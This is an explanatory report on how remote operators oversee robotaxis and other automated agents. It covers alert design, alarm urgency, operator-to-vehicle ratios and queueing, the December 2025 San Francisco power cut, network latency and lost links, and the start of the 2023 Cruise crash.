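The NTSB has not commented on the wording of the question. The criticisms here are the author's own, and investigators may find that the wording played no part.

The question combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. An operator who mistook it for a city bus would give the same answer as one who couldn't make out the lights. Strobe lights are also dark between flashes, so a still image or jerky video can make the signals look off when they are on.

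A wrong "yes" makes the car wait until the bus leaves, but a wrong "no" may let it drive past children who are crossing. If a wrong "no" is a thousand times as bad, the operator should answer "no" only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1 per cent. But a yes-or-no question encourages operators to give whichever answer seems more likely. An operator who is 95 per cent sure that the signals are off will probably answer "no", although the expected harm is about 50 times that of answering "yes". The NTSB does not mention a third option, such as "can't tell".

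The question as quoted also gives no evidence. The car had stopped, so its software presumably had some reason to think the bus was loading. Suppose it put the chance at 90 per cent and operators answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

or about one in three. If a second operator independently answered "no", it would fall to about 2 per cent, still too high to drive past. A car that combined the answer with its own evidence would therefore stay where it was.

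Waymo says its cars can reject advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argued that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. Rejection works best when the car has good evidence of its own, such as when it has detected a cyclist in the suggested path. It has less basis for overruling an answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

Time pressure may matter too. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it measures operators on correctness and handling time. Saving a few seconds helps little when the car has already stopped safely.

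### Six things an alert can contain

An alert can state what happened, where, how sure the agent is, what it will do next, what the operator may do, and by when. The table compares the published question with a fuller version. The operator's screen may have shown more than the words the NTSB quoted.

| Element | Published question | Fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A possible school bus with active signals | "Stopped for a school bus" |
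| Where | Not stated | An outline around the bus on the video |
| How sure the agent is | Not stated | "Signals on: 90% likely" |
| What it will do next | Not stated | "Staying stopped until the signals are off" |
| What the operator may do | Answer the question | Report the bus, lights and stop arms separately, with "can't tell" for each |
| By when | Not stated | "No deadline" |

Few alerts need all six elements in words. An outline on the video gives the location faster than a sentence, and a tactile signal can give the direction. The review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) sorts what a vehicle should explain into three layers. The first covers the vehicle's current state, goal and action. Arrows on a display can show an action without explaining the reasoning behind it. The field trials of off-road vehicles suggest that the cause matters more when something has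 failed.

An alert should state the agent's next action, especially when the operator is giving permission. May Mobility's operators can approve a driving choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, so they need to see exactly what they are approving.

A deadline is useful only if the alert also states what happens when it passes. Interiano wrote that at Aurora, a lorry that gets no reply makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. An operator who doesn't know this may believe the lorry is waiting in a live lane, and guess the answer to a difficult question instead of taking time over it.

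### Does telling operators more help?

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much an agent reveals about itself. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a widely used scheme based on Endsley's three levels of awareness. The agent shows its state, goals and actions at the first level, its reasoning at the second, and its predictions and their uncertainty at the third.

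Mercado and colleagues tested the scheme in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants managed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended plans, some of them wrong. They were better at deciding when to accept or reject a plan as the agent revealed more, and they did not report more workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 studies and found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, generally without added workload.

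More information does not always help. In 2016, Julia Wright and colleagues reported experiments in which participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Seeing the agent's reasons made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions, but they became more complacent again when the agent also showed how old its information was. Wright's team thought that the extra detail was ambiguous, because participants could not tell from the display whether an old report was still true.

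Showing uncertainty can help when people can act on it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that diagnosed whether ice was on the wings or the tail. The two conditions require opposite responses. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change as conditions changed had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a wrong response.

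*How Robots' Questions Affect the Accuracy of the Human Responses* (Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso, 2009) is closer to the Austin case. People answered a robot's questions about toy building blocks, and the supporting information that came with each question, such as the robot's own guess, affected how accurately they answered.

If an alert shows the agent's guess, people may simply agree with it. In Austin, agreement would probably have kept the car still. But if the car misidentifies a parked lorry as a school bus, an operator who defers to it provides no independent check. The operator could instead answer first, see the car's estimate only if the two answers differ, and then have to look again before the car moves. This would add time only when the answers differ, which is when a second look is justified.

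The amount of detail could also vary. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) treats the level of detail as a trade-off between understanding and mental effort, and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes changing an automated system's transparency during use. For a fleet, a predictable layout is probably safer, because an operator who switches between cars needs to find each item in the same place every time.

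### Matching the sound to the danger

An alert's sound or vibration conveys urgency before the operator reads any text. Urgency mapping means using the most urgent-seeming signals for the most urgent situations. Finley and Cohen (1991) played common operating-theatre alarms to anaesthetists and found that how urgent an alarm sounded had little to do with how urgent the medical problem was.

Designers can control how urgent a warning sounds by changing properties such as pitch, speed and rhythm. In *Improving Auditory Warning Design* (1991), Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis varied these properties, then used the results to build new warnings with a predicted order of urgency. Listeners' rankings closely matched the prediction.

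Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993) then measured how strongly each property affects urgency. They used Stevens's power law, a standard formula for sensations:

perceived urgency = k × (property)ⁿ

Here k is a constant and n is an exponent that differs between properties. The higher the exponent, the more a small change in the property affects perceived urgency. To double perceived urgency, a designer has to multiply the property by 2 to the power 1/n.

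| Property | Exponent n | Multiply by this to double urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the pulses | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Number of repetitions | 0.50 | 4 |
| Pitch | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| Inharmonicity (how far the overtones depart from a musical series) | 0.12 | More than 300 |

Speed is therefore the most practical control. Increasing the rate from three pulses a second to five nearly doubles the urgency, while getting the same effect from pitch would mean raising a 500 Hz tone to about 3,100 Hz. The exponents come from listeners' ratings in quiet laboratories, so they are better for ranking alarms by urgency than for predicting how much faster someone will respond.

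Louder sounds also seem more urgent, but Roy Patterson, who advised on aircraft warnings in the early 1980s, found some warnings so loud that crews' first reaction was to silence them. He recommended setting warnings 15 to 25 decibels above the quietest level crews could hear over the cockpit noise. In a driving simulator, Wiese and Lee (2004) found that more urgent alerts produced faster reactions, but more annoying ones increased workload. An operator who hears an alert forty times a shift needs one that sounds no more urgent than its message.

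A spoken alert can convey urgency through both its wording and its tone of voice. Listeners rate "danger" as more urgent than "caution", and the same word seems more urgent when spoken in an urgent tone. A designer who uses a calm synthetic voice for every message cannot use tone to signal urgency.

Vibration follows much the same rules as sound. White and Krausman (2015) found that tactile patterns felt more urgent when the vibration was stronger or the gaps between pulses were shorter. People can identify few levels of intensity, so varying the gap is usually better, as with sound. Politis, Brewster and Pollick (2013) tested visual, audible and tactile warnings for drivers, designed to convey three levels of urgency. Participants rated warnings as more urgent when they used more senses. If a system uses all three senses for every message, it can't make a collision warning seem more urgent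 by adding another.

### Priorities and melodies in hospitals

IEC 60601-1-8, an international standard for alarms on medical equipment, bases an alarm's priority on the harm that could follow if nobody responds and how soon that harm would begin.

| Possible harm if nobody responds | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
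| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" means that a person usually has too little time to correct the problem, and "prompt" means that they usually have enough. A high-priority alarm has a burst of ten pulses and a flashing red light. A medium-priority alarm has three pulses and a flashing yellow light. A low-priority alarm has a steady light and may also sound one or two pulses.

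By this rule, the Austin question deserved a low priority, because if nobody had answered, the car would presumably have stayed behind the bus until its signals were turned off. The danger was a wrong answer rather than a late one. Designers should therefore rate each request both for how soon it needs an answer and for how much harm a wrong answer could do. A request like the one in Austin should arrive quietly but require a careful look, because an urgent tone would push the operator to hurry.

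The first edition of the standard, published in 2003, also offered melodies to identify the source of an alarm, such as the heart or the supply of drugs. The melodies were hard to learn. *Are Melodic Medical Equipment Alarms Easily Learned?* (Wee and Sanderson, 2008) found that almost none of the nurses tested could name every alarm after two training sessions. The standard used rhythm and the number of notes to show priority, so melodies of the same priority differed mainly in pitch, which most people are poor at identifying.

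*The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* (Edworthy and colleagues, 2017) compared the melodies with several alternatives. Listeners did best with everyday sounds, known as auditory icons. McNeer and colleagues (2018) also found that clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit identified icons faster and more accurately than the melodies.

An amendment in 2020 therefore introduced auditory icons, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem and rattling pills for a problem with medication. Each icon comes with an "auditory pointer", a short abstract sound that attracts attention and indicates the priority. Designers can adjust the pointer's urgency without changing the icon, so the icon keeps the same meaning at every priority. A robotaxi system could similarly use the sound of a car door for an open door. It should reserve the sound of screeching tyres for a likely collision,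 because such sounds can provoke needless braking.

### One warning or two

A two-stage warning gives an early, mild signal and then a stronger one if the danger grows. The graded alarms discussed earlier instead show how likely a hazard is. Likelihood is separate from urgency, because an obstacle can be certain but distant, or uncertain but only two seconds away.

TCAS, a well-established system that warns airliner crews of other aircraft, alerts in two stages. About 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic", and the crew looks for the other aircraft. If the conflict remains at about 15 to 35 seconds, it gives an instruction such as "climb, climb". The first alert gives the crew time to understand the situation before they get an instruction that they only have to follow.

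People also need a clear rule about which instruction to follow when an alert conflicts with someone's order. In July 2002, a crew over southern Germany followed a controller's order to descend despite an instruction to climb from TCAS, their collision-avoidance system. The other aircraft was descending as its own TCAS instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people.

Lee, Hoffman and Hayes tested graded and single-stage warnings with distracted drivers in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (2004). With graded warnings, drivers kept a larger safety margin, trusted the warnings more, and made fewer inappropriate responses to unnecessary ones. This is good evidence for people who are already driving, but it does not show how much an early warning would help an operator who first has to understand the scene.

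In principle, such an operator has more to gain. An operator can need 20 seconds to take in a traffic scene from video, and a car at 30 mph covers about 270 metres in that time. Fleet data can show a closed road that far ahead, but not a child who steps out from behind a van.

Many early warnings will need no action from the operator. Waymo's cars settle most of their requests themselves, so an audible first stage would interrupt operators mainly for problems the cars were about to solve. A silent change on the fleet map would suit the first stage better, with sound or vibration only when the car needs an answer.

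### Directional and general warnings

Unlike a general warning, a directional one shows operators where to look. Ho, Tan and Spence (2005) buzzed people on the stomach or back while they watched for sudden changes in the distance to the car ahead or behind. People responded faster when the buzz came from the same direction as the event. This held even when the direction was right only half the time, which suggests that the buzz drew attention automatically. A wrong direction can therefore delay the response.

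An alert's direction may matter less when the hazard is easy to find. *Effects of Single Versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings et al., 2007) compared one master alarm with separate alarms for different kinds of collision. Drivers in a simulated car reacted about as quickly to the master alarm as to the separate ones. They could see the road, so they had few places to look.

An operator with twelve video feeds first needs to know which car is in trouble. Highlighting that car's feed, or playing an alert sound from that side of the desk, is likely to save more time than a cue showing which side of the car the hazard is on. The cue about the hazard's side becomes useful once the operator is looking at the right feed. Designers should test whether operators understand it correctly, because a buzz on the left could mean "look left" or "steer left", and the wrong reading would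 send the car towards the hazard.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interfaces. Depending on the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
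- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop the system safely

The article sets no limits on false alarms or response times and does not specify what an alert must contain. A provider could argue that a yes-or-no question is enough to comply, while a regulator could reply that nobody can interpret a request correctly without knowing how sure the system is and what the answer will do. The duty to guard against over-reliance concerns people who trust machines too much, but the article does not directly address a machine acting on a person's mistake, which appears to have happened in Austin.

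The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robotaxis, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval legislation. Lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they write new rules under that legislation.

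## How many agents can one person answer for?

How many agents one person can answer for depends on how often the agents ask for help, how long each answer takes, and whether the requests tend to come at the same time. Robotaxi companies publish little about any of these, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

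Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 operators on duty for 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026, or one person for about 43 cars. The ratio on the road is probably different, because some cars are parked or charging, and some of the 70 operators handle collisions and the emergency services. At a San Francisco hearing on 2 March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

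Waymo has 70 people on duty around the clock for 3,000 cars, but that doesn't show how rarely the cars need help. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and the staff provide 11,760 hours of work in that time, or one hour for every 340 miles. If each answer took a minute and nobody was ever idle, staff could answer a request about every six miles. The real rate may be far lower, but the staffing figure supports a weaker claim than the website Human Progress makes when it argues that 70 people could not cover the fleet unless the cars handled the vast majority of situations alone.

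Human Progress also says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule. Those operators may have watched the cars continuously, so the two ratios may not describe the same job.

None of the seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry said how often its cars request remote help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently. Waymo called its rate a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional came closest, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 per cent. Those figures show that the reasons for requests have changed, but not how often the cars make them.

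The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also found that only Waymo uses staff overseas. About half of its remote assistance staff work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. No federal standards cover these operations. Markey has introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report unplanned stoppages. Outsiders could use those reports to see when remote staff are failing to keep up.

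### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, gave a formula for it in 2003:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. While one agent works alone, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, which makes NT/IT + 1 agents in total.

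Suppose a car drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help. Its fan-out is 59/1 + 1 = 60, so 50 people could answer for 3,000 cars. This assumes that no two cars need the same operator at the same time and that the operator starts helping each car immediately.

Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell corrected the formula in 2008 by adding the time that vehicles spend waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

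A vehicle waits while the operator gets oriented and decides what to do, is busy with other vehicles, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could control (the fan-out) by up to 67 per cent. Most of the delay occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator had to deal only with exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

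The traffic-video study described earlier found that people can need 20 seconds to take in a scene. If an operator needs that long before the minute of help begins, the fan-out of 60 falls to about 45. If the car also waits 40 seconds for the operator to become free, the fan-out falls to about 30.

Of these waits, getting oriented takes up the operator's time, while queueing delays only the vehicle. The corrected formula therefore estimates how many vehicles one person can keep working properly, which may be fewer than the number needed to keep that person busy.

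### A queue with invented numbers

Waymo's operators share one pool of requests, so queueing theory describes their work better than a per-person fan-out does. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes one minute, 50 requests arrive each minute and, on average, 50 of the 70 staff are busy.

The other 20 keep most requests from having to wait. Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, assumes that requests arrive at random and that some answers take much longer than others. With 70 staff, it predicts that only about one request in 200 has to wait. If each answer takes 20 seconds longer, about 67 people are busy on average and nearly three requests in five have to wait. A small delay in understanding each scene can therefore use up almost all the spare capacity.

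If each car starts sending two requests an hour, 100 requests arrive each minute. The staff answer 70, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute at first. The growth slows because waiting cars don't send new requests, but it stops only when about 900 cars are waiting or getting help. A new request then waits about 12 minutes. Once each car goes back to one request an hour, the backlog takes another half-hour to clear.

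### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced this precaution during its early deployment and that it had worked in smaller power cuts.

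Most of what follows comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January, and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), followed two weeks later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Signals begin to fail; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for some hours |
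| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops were waits in ordinary traffic and had nothing to do with dark signals.

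SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency thinks these counts are too low because its staff were busy with the emergency.

The outage fits the pattern in the invented queue. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, cars stood waiting, and the trouble continued after Waymo stopped taking passengers. But Waymo has not published how many requests arrived, how long they waited or how many people were on duty. The February figures may not apply to that night either, since Republic World (2025) put the fleet at just over 2,500 cars at the time.

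Judging by Waymo's own numbers, the timing of requests seems to have mattered more than the total. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, about 11 people could have handled them all had they been spread evenly over 11 hours. Either the requests were heavily concentrated in the early evening, or each one took much longer than a minute, or few of the staff could take them. Waymo gives each request only to operators certified for that type, so the pool for any one question may be much smaller than 70.

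Waymo told Markey that its cars settle the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, but according to the filing, cars that request help with a dark traffic signal wait for an answer. A slow answer matters little if the car can continue without it, but leaves the car blocking the road if it has to wait.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That fairly describes the slow response, but the software contained the rule that triggered so many requests for remote help. Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the outage showed that regulators should govern how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

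### Why a shared pool fails

A shared pool works well when agents need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a door a passenger left open, because busy moments in one place then coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. If the 70 people in the example worked as ten separate teams of seven, each with 300 cars, about one request in three would have to wait, compared with one in 200 in a single pool.

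That advantage disappears when the requests share a cause. If a blackout makes 800 of the 3,000 cars request help within the same ten minutes, those cars send 80 requests a minute. The other 2,200 send about 37, so staff who can answer 70 requests a minute receive about 117. Waymo told Markey that it forecasts demand by city, time of day and miles driven. Such forecasts work well for an ordinary Saturday but can't anticipate a substation fire. Waymo's four centres also back each other up if one fails, but this adds no capacity when all four are busy.

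More staff would help, but calling people in takes time. Waymo's director of product management told the March hearing that the company can increase remote staffing with demand, but KQED reports that another representative could not say how many extra people it had hired for surges. A company can also reduce demand. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they are overloaded. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged, by which time about 700 cars would have been waiting in the invented queue. Even after a suspension, the cars still have to drive back past the same dark traffic signals.

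The best remedy is to apply one answer to many cars, much as process plants group the alarms that follow from a single fault. Waymo says it can now mark a region as having a power outage, so that cars there have this context and ask for help less often. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should help managers act sooner. However, an operator who marks the wrong area misinforms every car in it.

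### Which request comes first

When staff can't answer every request, the order in which they respond matters. Answering requests as they arrive is simple, but it can leave a car that is blocking an ambulance waiting behind dozens that are blocking nobody. A well-known rule from queueing theory ranks each request by the harm a minute's delay would cause, divided by the time needed to answer it. The values below are invented.

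| Request | Cost of each minute's delay | Minutes to answer | Cost ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car blocking an ambulance | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Car waiting at a dark signal | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Car blocking a bus | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Parked car with a possibly dirty cabin | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

The dark signal ranks above the bus, even though delaying the bus does more harm per minute. Answering the signal first delays the bus by half a minute, which does 5 units of harm, while answering the bus first delays the car at the signal by five minutes, which does 15. During a long overload, low-ranked requests might never get an answer, so the system should raise their rank as they wait.

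The rule assumes that each request is independent. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the outage. He wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that operators might have to free particular cars first, and that this is hard if the system treats each car separately. A queue could account for this by adding the delays of all the trapped cars to that of the car trapping them.

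A car may also fail to detect how much harm it is doing. City dispatchers knew which cars were in the way, but they had to report them through Waymo's hotline, which had its own queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. In another case, the city messaged companies at 5:32 p.m. to keep away from a fire. At 5:53, a dispatcher was still on hold about a Waymo car blocking the street.

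A 2024 state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that lets emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. The city also wants its "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, so that neither the cars nor the dispatchers have to wait in a queue. Waymo did not commit to this at the hearing, but said it was creating a triage system for operational problems.

### Waiting for a break

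An urgent request may arrive while every operator is busy. In an experiment published in 2002, the computer scientist Daniel McFarlane compared four ways of interrupting 36 people with a second task while they played a computer game that needed constant attention.

| Method | When the interruption appears |
|---|---|
| Immediate | At once |
| Negotiated | After a signal, when the person accepts it |
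| Mediated | When software judges that the person is less busy |
| Scheduled | At fixed times |

People did best overall when they could choose when to accept an interruption, but they sometimes put it off for a long time. Interrupting them immediately got the quickest response but caused more mistakes. McFarlane recommended immediate interruption only when small delays matter.

Later studies looked for better moments to interrupt. Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan reported in 2006 that people interrupted in the middle of a task took 3 to 27 per cent longer to finish it than people interrupted between tasks, and made twice as many errors. In 2008, Shamsi Iqbal and Bailey tested software that held notifications until it detected a natural break in people's computer work. People reacted to these notifications faster and felt less frustrated than when notifications appeared immediately. The tasks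 were office work, in which a delay did no harm.

When a large pool of operators shares the requests, the system seldom needs to interrupt anyone. If 70 busy operators each take a minute per request, one of them finishes about every second, and the most urgent request can go to that person. When one person supervises five drones alone, the system has to weigh delaying an alert against interrupting the operator. It could hold a low-battery warning until the operator finishes a landing, but it has to interrupt the landing for a collision warning.

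### Moving between scenes

An operator who has just finished one request still needs time to switch to the next. Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed in 1995 that people respond more slowly just after changing tasks, even when they know the change is coming and have time to prepare. Their tasks involved single letters and digits, and the delay was a fraction of a second. A remote operator also has to make sense of an unfamiliar street, which takes far longer. Someone who answers 40 requests an hour and needs 20 seconds to take in each scene spends over 13 minutes an hour getting oriented.

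Software can reduce the time an operator needs to understand each request by sending them several in a row from the same junction, or by returning a car to the person who last helped it. During the blackout, someone who had just checked one crossing could have answered the next car there within seconds. But reserving requests for particular people could leave a car waiting for its usual operator while other operators are idle. The software should choose a familiar operator only if that person is free or about to be.

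Repetition is also risky because an operator who has approved the same junction nine times may approve it a tenth time without noticing that a police officer has started directing traffic.

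## What if the link is slow or lost, or the agent misreports its own state?

Operators can judge what they see well and still make the wrong choice because the picture is old or has stopped updating. A car can also incorrectly identify what has happened to it, as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in October 2023 before it dragged an injured woman along the road.

### Where the delay comes from

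Delay builds up in small steps. The times in this table are invented, but they add up to a plausible total for a mobile network.

| Stage | Main cause of delay | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Waiting for the camera's next frame | 30 ms |
| Encoding | Compressing the video | 40 ms |
| Network to the operator | Distance, weak signal, queues, resending lost data | 80 ms |
| Decoding and display | Unpacking the video, waiting for the screen to refresh | 50 ms |
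| Command to the car | The network again, then the steering or brakes | 100 ms |

The first four stages, from the camera's lens to the operator's screen, make up what engineers call glass-to-glass latency. Doubling the network's speed would cut the 300 milliseconds by less than a third, because much of the delay comes from the camera, the computers and the screen.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4.2 metres, roughly its own length, in 300 milliseconds. If a driver in the car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, and stops just short of an obstacle, a remote driver with the same reactions but a 300-millisecond link delay would start braking 4.2 metres later and hit the obstacle at about 29 km/h.

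### The delay at which driving gets worse

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a mobile robot under several delays. Their speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The statistics imply that there were only ten participants, so smaller delays may do harm that the study could not detect. Accuracy kept falling as the delay grew. The researchers suggest that people stop slowing down at about 400 milliseconds, because speeds at 400 and 500 milliseconds did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, since the margin of error allows for a drop in speed larger than the one measured between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

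A simulated car failed more abruptly as the delay grew. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports 180 runs in which the picture reached the driver late. The car kept its lane reliably when the picture was less than 150 milliseconds old, but by 225 milliseconds it failed to complete most runs. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner. Late steering corrections can arrive after the car has begun to swing back and add to the next swing, much as late forces make a force-feedback control bounce.

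A lane-keeping program did the driving in those runs. A person could slow down or look further ahead, so the figures don't set a limit for human drivers. But the simulated road had no moving traffic, and traffic would have made a person's task harder.

People who operate robot arms cope with long delays by moving a little, waiting to see the result and moving again, as William Ferrell of MIT reported in 1965. This works for turning a valve, but a car in traffic can't pause after every turn of the wheel. Delay matters much less in remote assistance, because the car drives itself while the operator answers. Motional's 380-millisecond round trip would make steering difficult but adds little to a reply that takes several seconds.

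### Predicting where the car is now

A predictive display shows where the car should be now, drawn over a slightly old camera picture. The computer at the desk calculates where the car will be when the next command arrives, and draws an outline there. It uses the time the camera took each frame, the car's speed at that moment and the commands the operator has sent since. The outline responds as soon as the operator turns the wheel. Antal Bejczy and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory described the idea for robot arms in 1990 as a "phantom robot", which moved at once while the real arm followed.

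The prediction covers only the operator's own vehicle. If a child runs into the road, the operator won't see the child until the delayed video arrives. The outline also depends on a model of how the car handles, so on ice the outline may turn the corner while the car slides straight on.

Software can display the prediction and also use it to guide the vehicle. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tests such a method with nine people who had never driven remotely under delay. The researchers counted a run as valid only if the vehicle did not roll over, leave the road for five seconds or average less than 18 km/h. This rule excludes the worst failures from the averages, so a comparison between two aids should also include the number of failed runs with each.

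Variable delay can be harder to handle than constant delay, even when the average is the same. With a constant delay of 200 milliseconds, a driver at 50 km/h can learn to turn about 2.8 metres early. If the delay varies between 100 and 300 milliseconds, turning 2.8 metres early can be wrong by up to 1.4 metres in either direction, and the driver can't tell which direction. The video may also stall and then jump, which makes the car seem to lurch. Neither of the delay studies tested this directly, and the simulated car had a constant delay in every run.

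A buffer can even out the delay by holding early frames until they are as old as the late ones. If nearly all frames arrive within 300 milliseconds, the operator sees steady video that is always 300 milliseconds old. That suits an operator who is only watching. Because the buffer adds delay, an operator who is steering may do better with a lower speed and a clear display of the current delay instead.

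### When the messages stop

A quiet link can mean that nothing has happened or that messages aren't getting through. To tell these apart, the car sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and the control centre treats the link as lost when several in a row fail to arrive. This also partly answers Bainbridge's question of who would notice if an alarm stopped working.

As with any alarm threshold, a shorter time-out detects failures sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a car sends ten heartbeats a second and the desk raises an alarm when three in a row are missing. If one message in 100 disappears at random, each car will produce a false alarm about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 3,000 cars will produce more than 100 an hour. Real losses cluster in tunnels and behind buildings, so the true rate would probably be higher. Waiting for ten missing messages would remove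 almost all the random false alarms, but it would take a full second, in which a remotely driven car at 50 km/h would travel 14 metres.

The car and the operator therefore need different time-outs. The car can begin to slow after 0.3 seconds, since a brief false alarm does little harm. A silent grey mark is enough to alert the operator to a short gap in the signal, with a sound added if the gap lasts longer than usual for that stretch of road.

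Heartbeats should run in both directions, because a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. An operator might see live video and press the brake without the command reaching the car. If the car returns a receipt for each command, the desk can show when commands aren't arriving. The heartbeat also has to come from the right component. A heartbeat generated by the car's modem shows only that the modem works, and it can continue after the cameras and driving software have crashed.

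Every reading on the screen needs a time of measurement, and the display should mark it as stale once it is too old to use. That limit depends on the reading. A battery level from a minute ago is fine, but the position of a car travelling at 50 km/h could be off by most of a kilometre after a minute. Stale values should turn grey and show their age rather than vanish, because it is still useful for the operator to know where the car was last seen.

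A frozen picture is more dangerous than a blank one because it can pass for live video. An operator who sees a frozen picture of an empty crossing may send the car across. The risk is greatest when a robotaxi requests help, because the car has often stopped and even its live picture barely moves. The display should cover the video with a warning when new frames stop arriving. A moving icon drawn by the operator's own computer is a poor substitute, since it will keep moving after the video stops. The operator's station also needs to compare successive frames, because a jammed camera can send the same image repeatedly with new timestamps.

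An agent's response to a lost link depends on how much it was relying on the operator. A robotaxi that drives itself can usually finish its trip. A car that someone was steering remotely must not keep carrying out the last command, which might have been to accelerate. It should brake along a path it can check with its own sensors, and it needs enough automation to avoid stopping on a railway crossing. A drone may hover, land or fly home, but any of these can be the wrong choice. Hovering drains the battery, and a straight path home may run into a crane.

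Commands queued during a break in contact can be dangerous when the link returns. A car may receive permission to cross a junction ten seconds late, after the traffic has changed. Each command should therefore carry an expiry time, and the car should wait for a fresh instruction after reconnecting.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her with it. According to Cruise, the car had classified the collision as a side impact rather than a head-on one.

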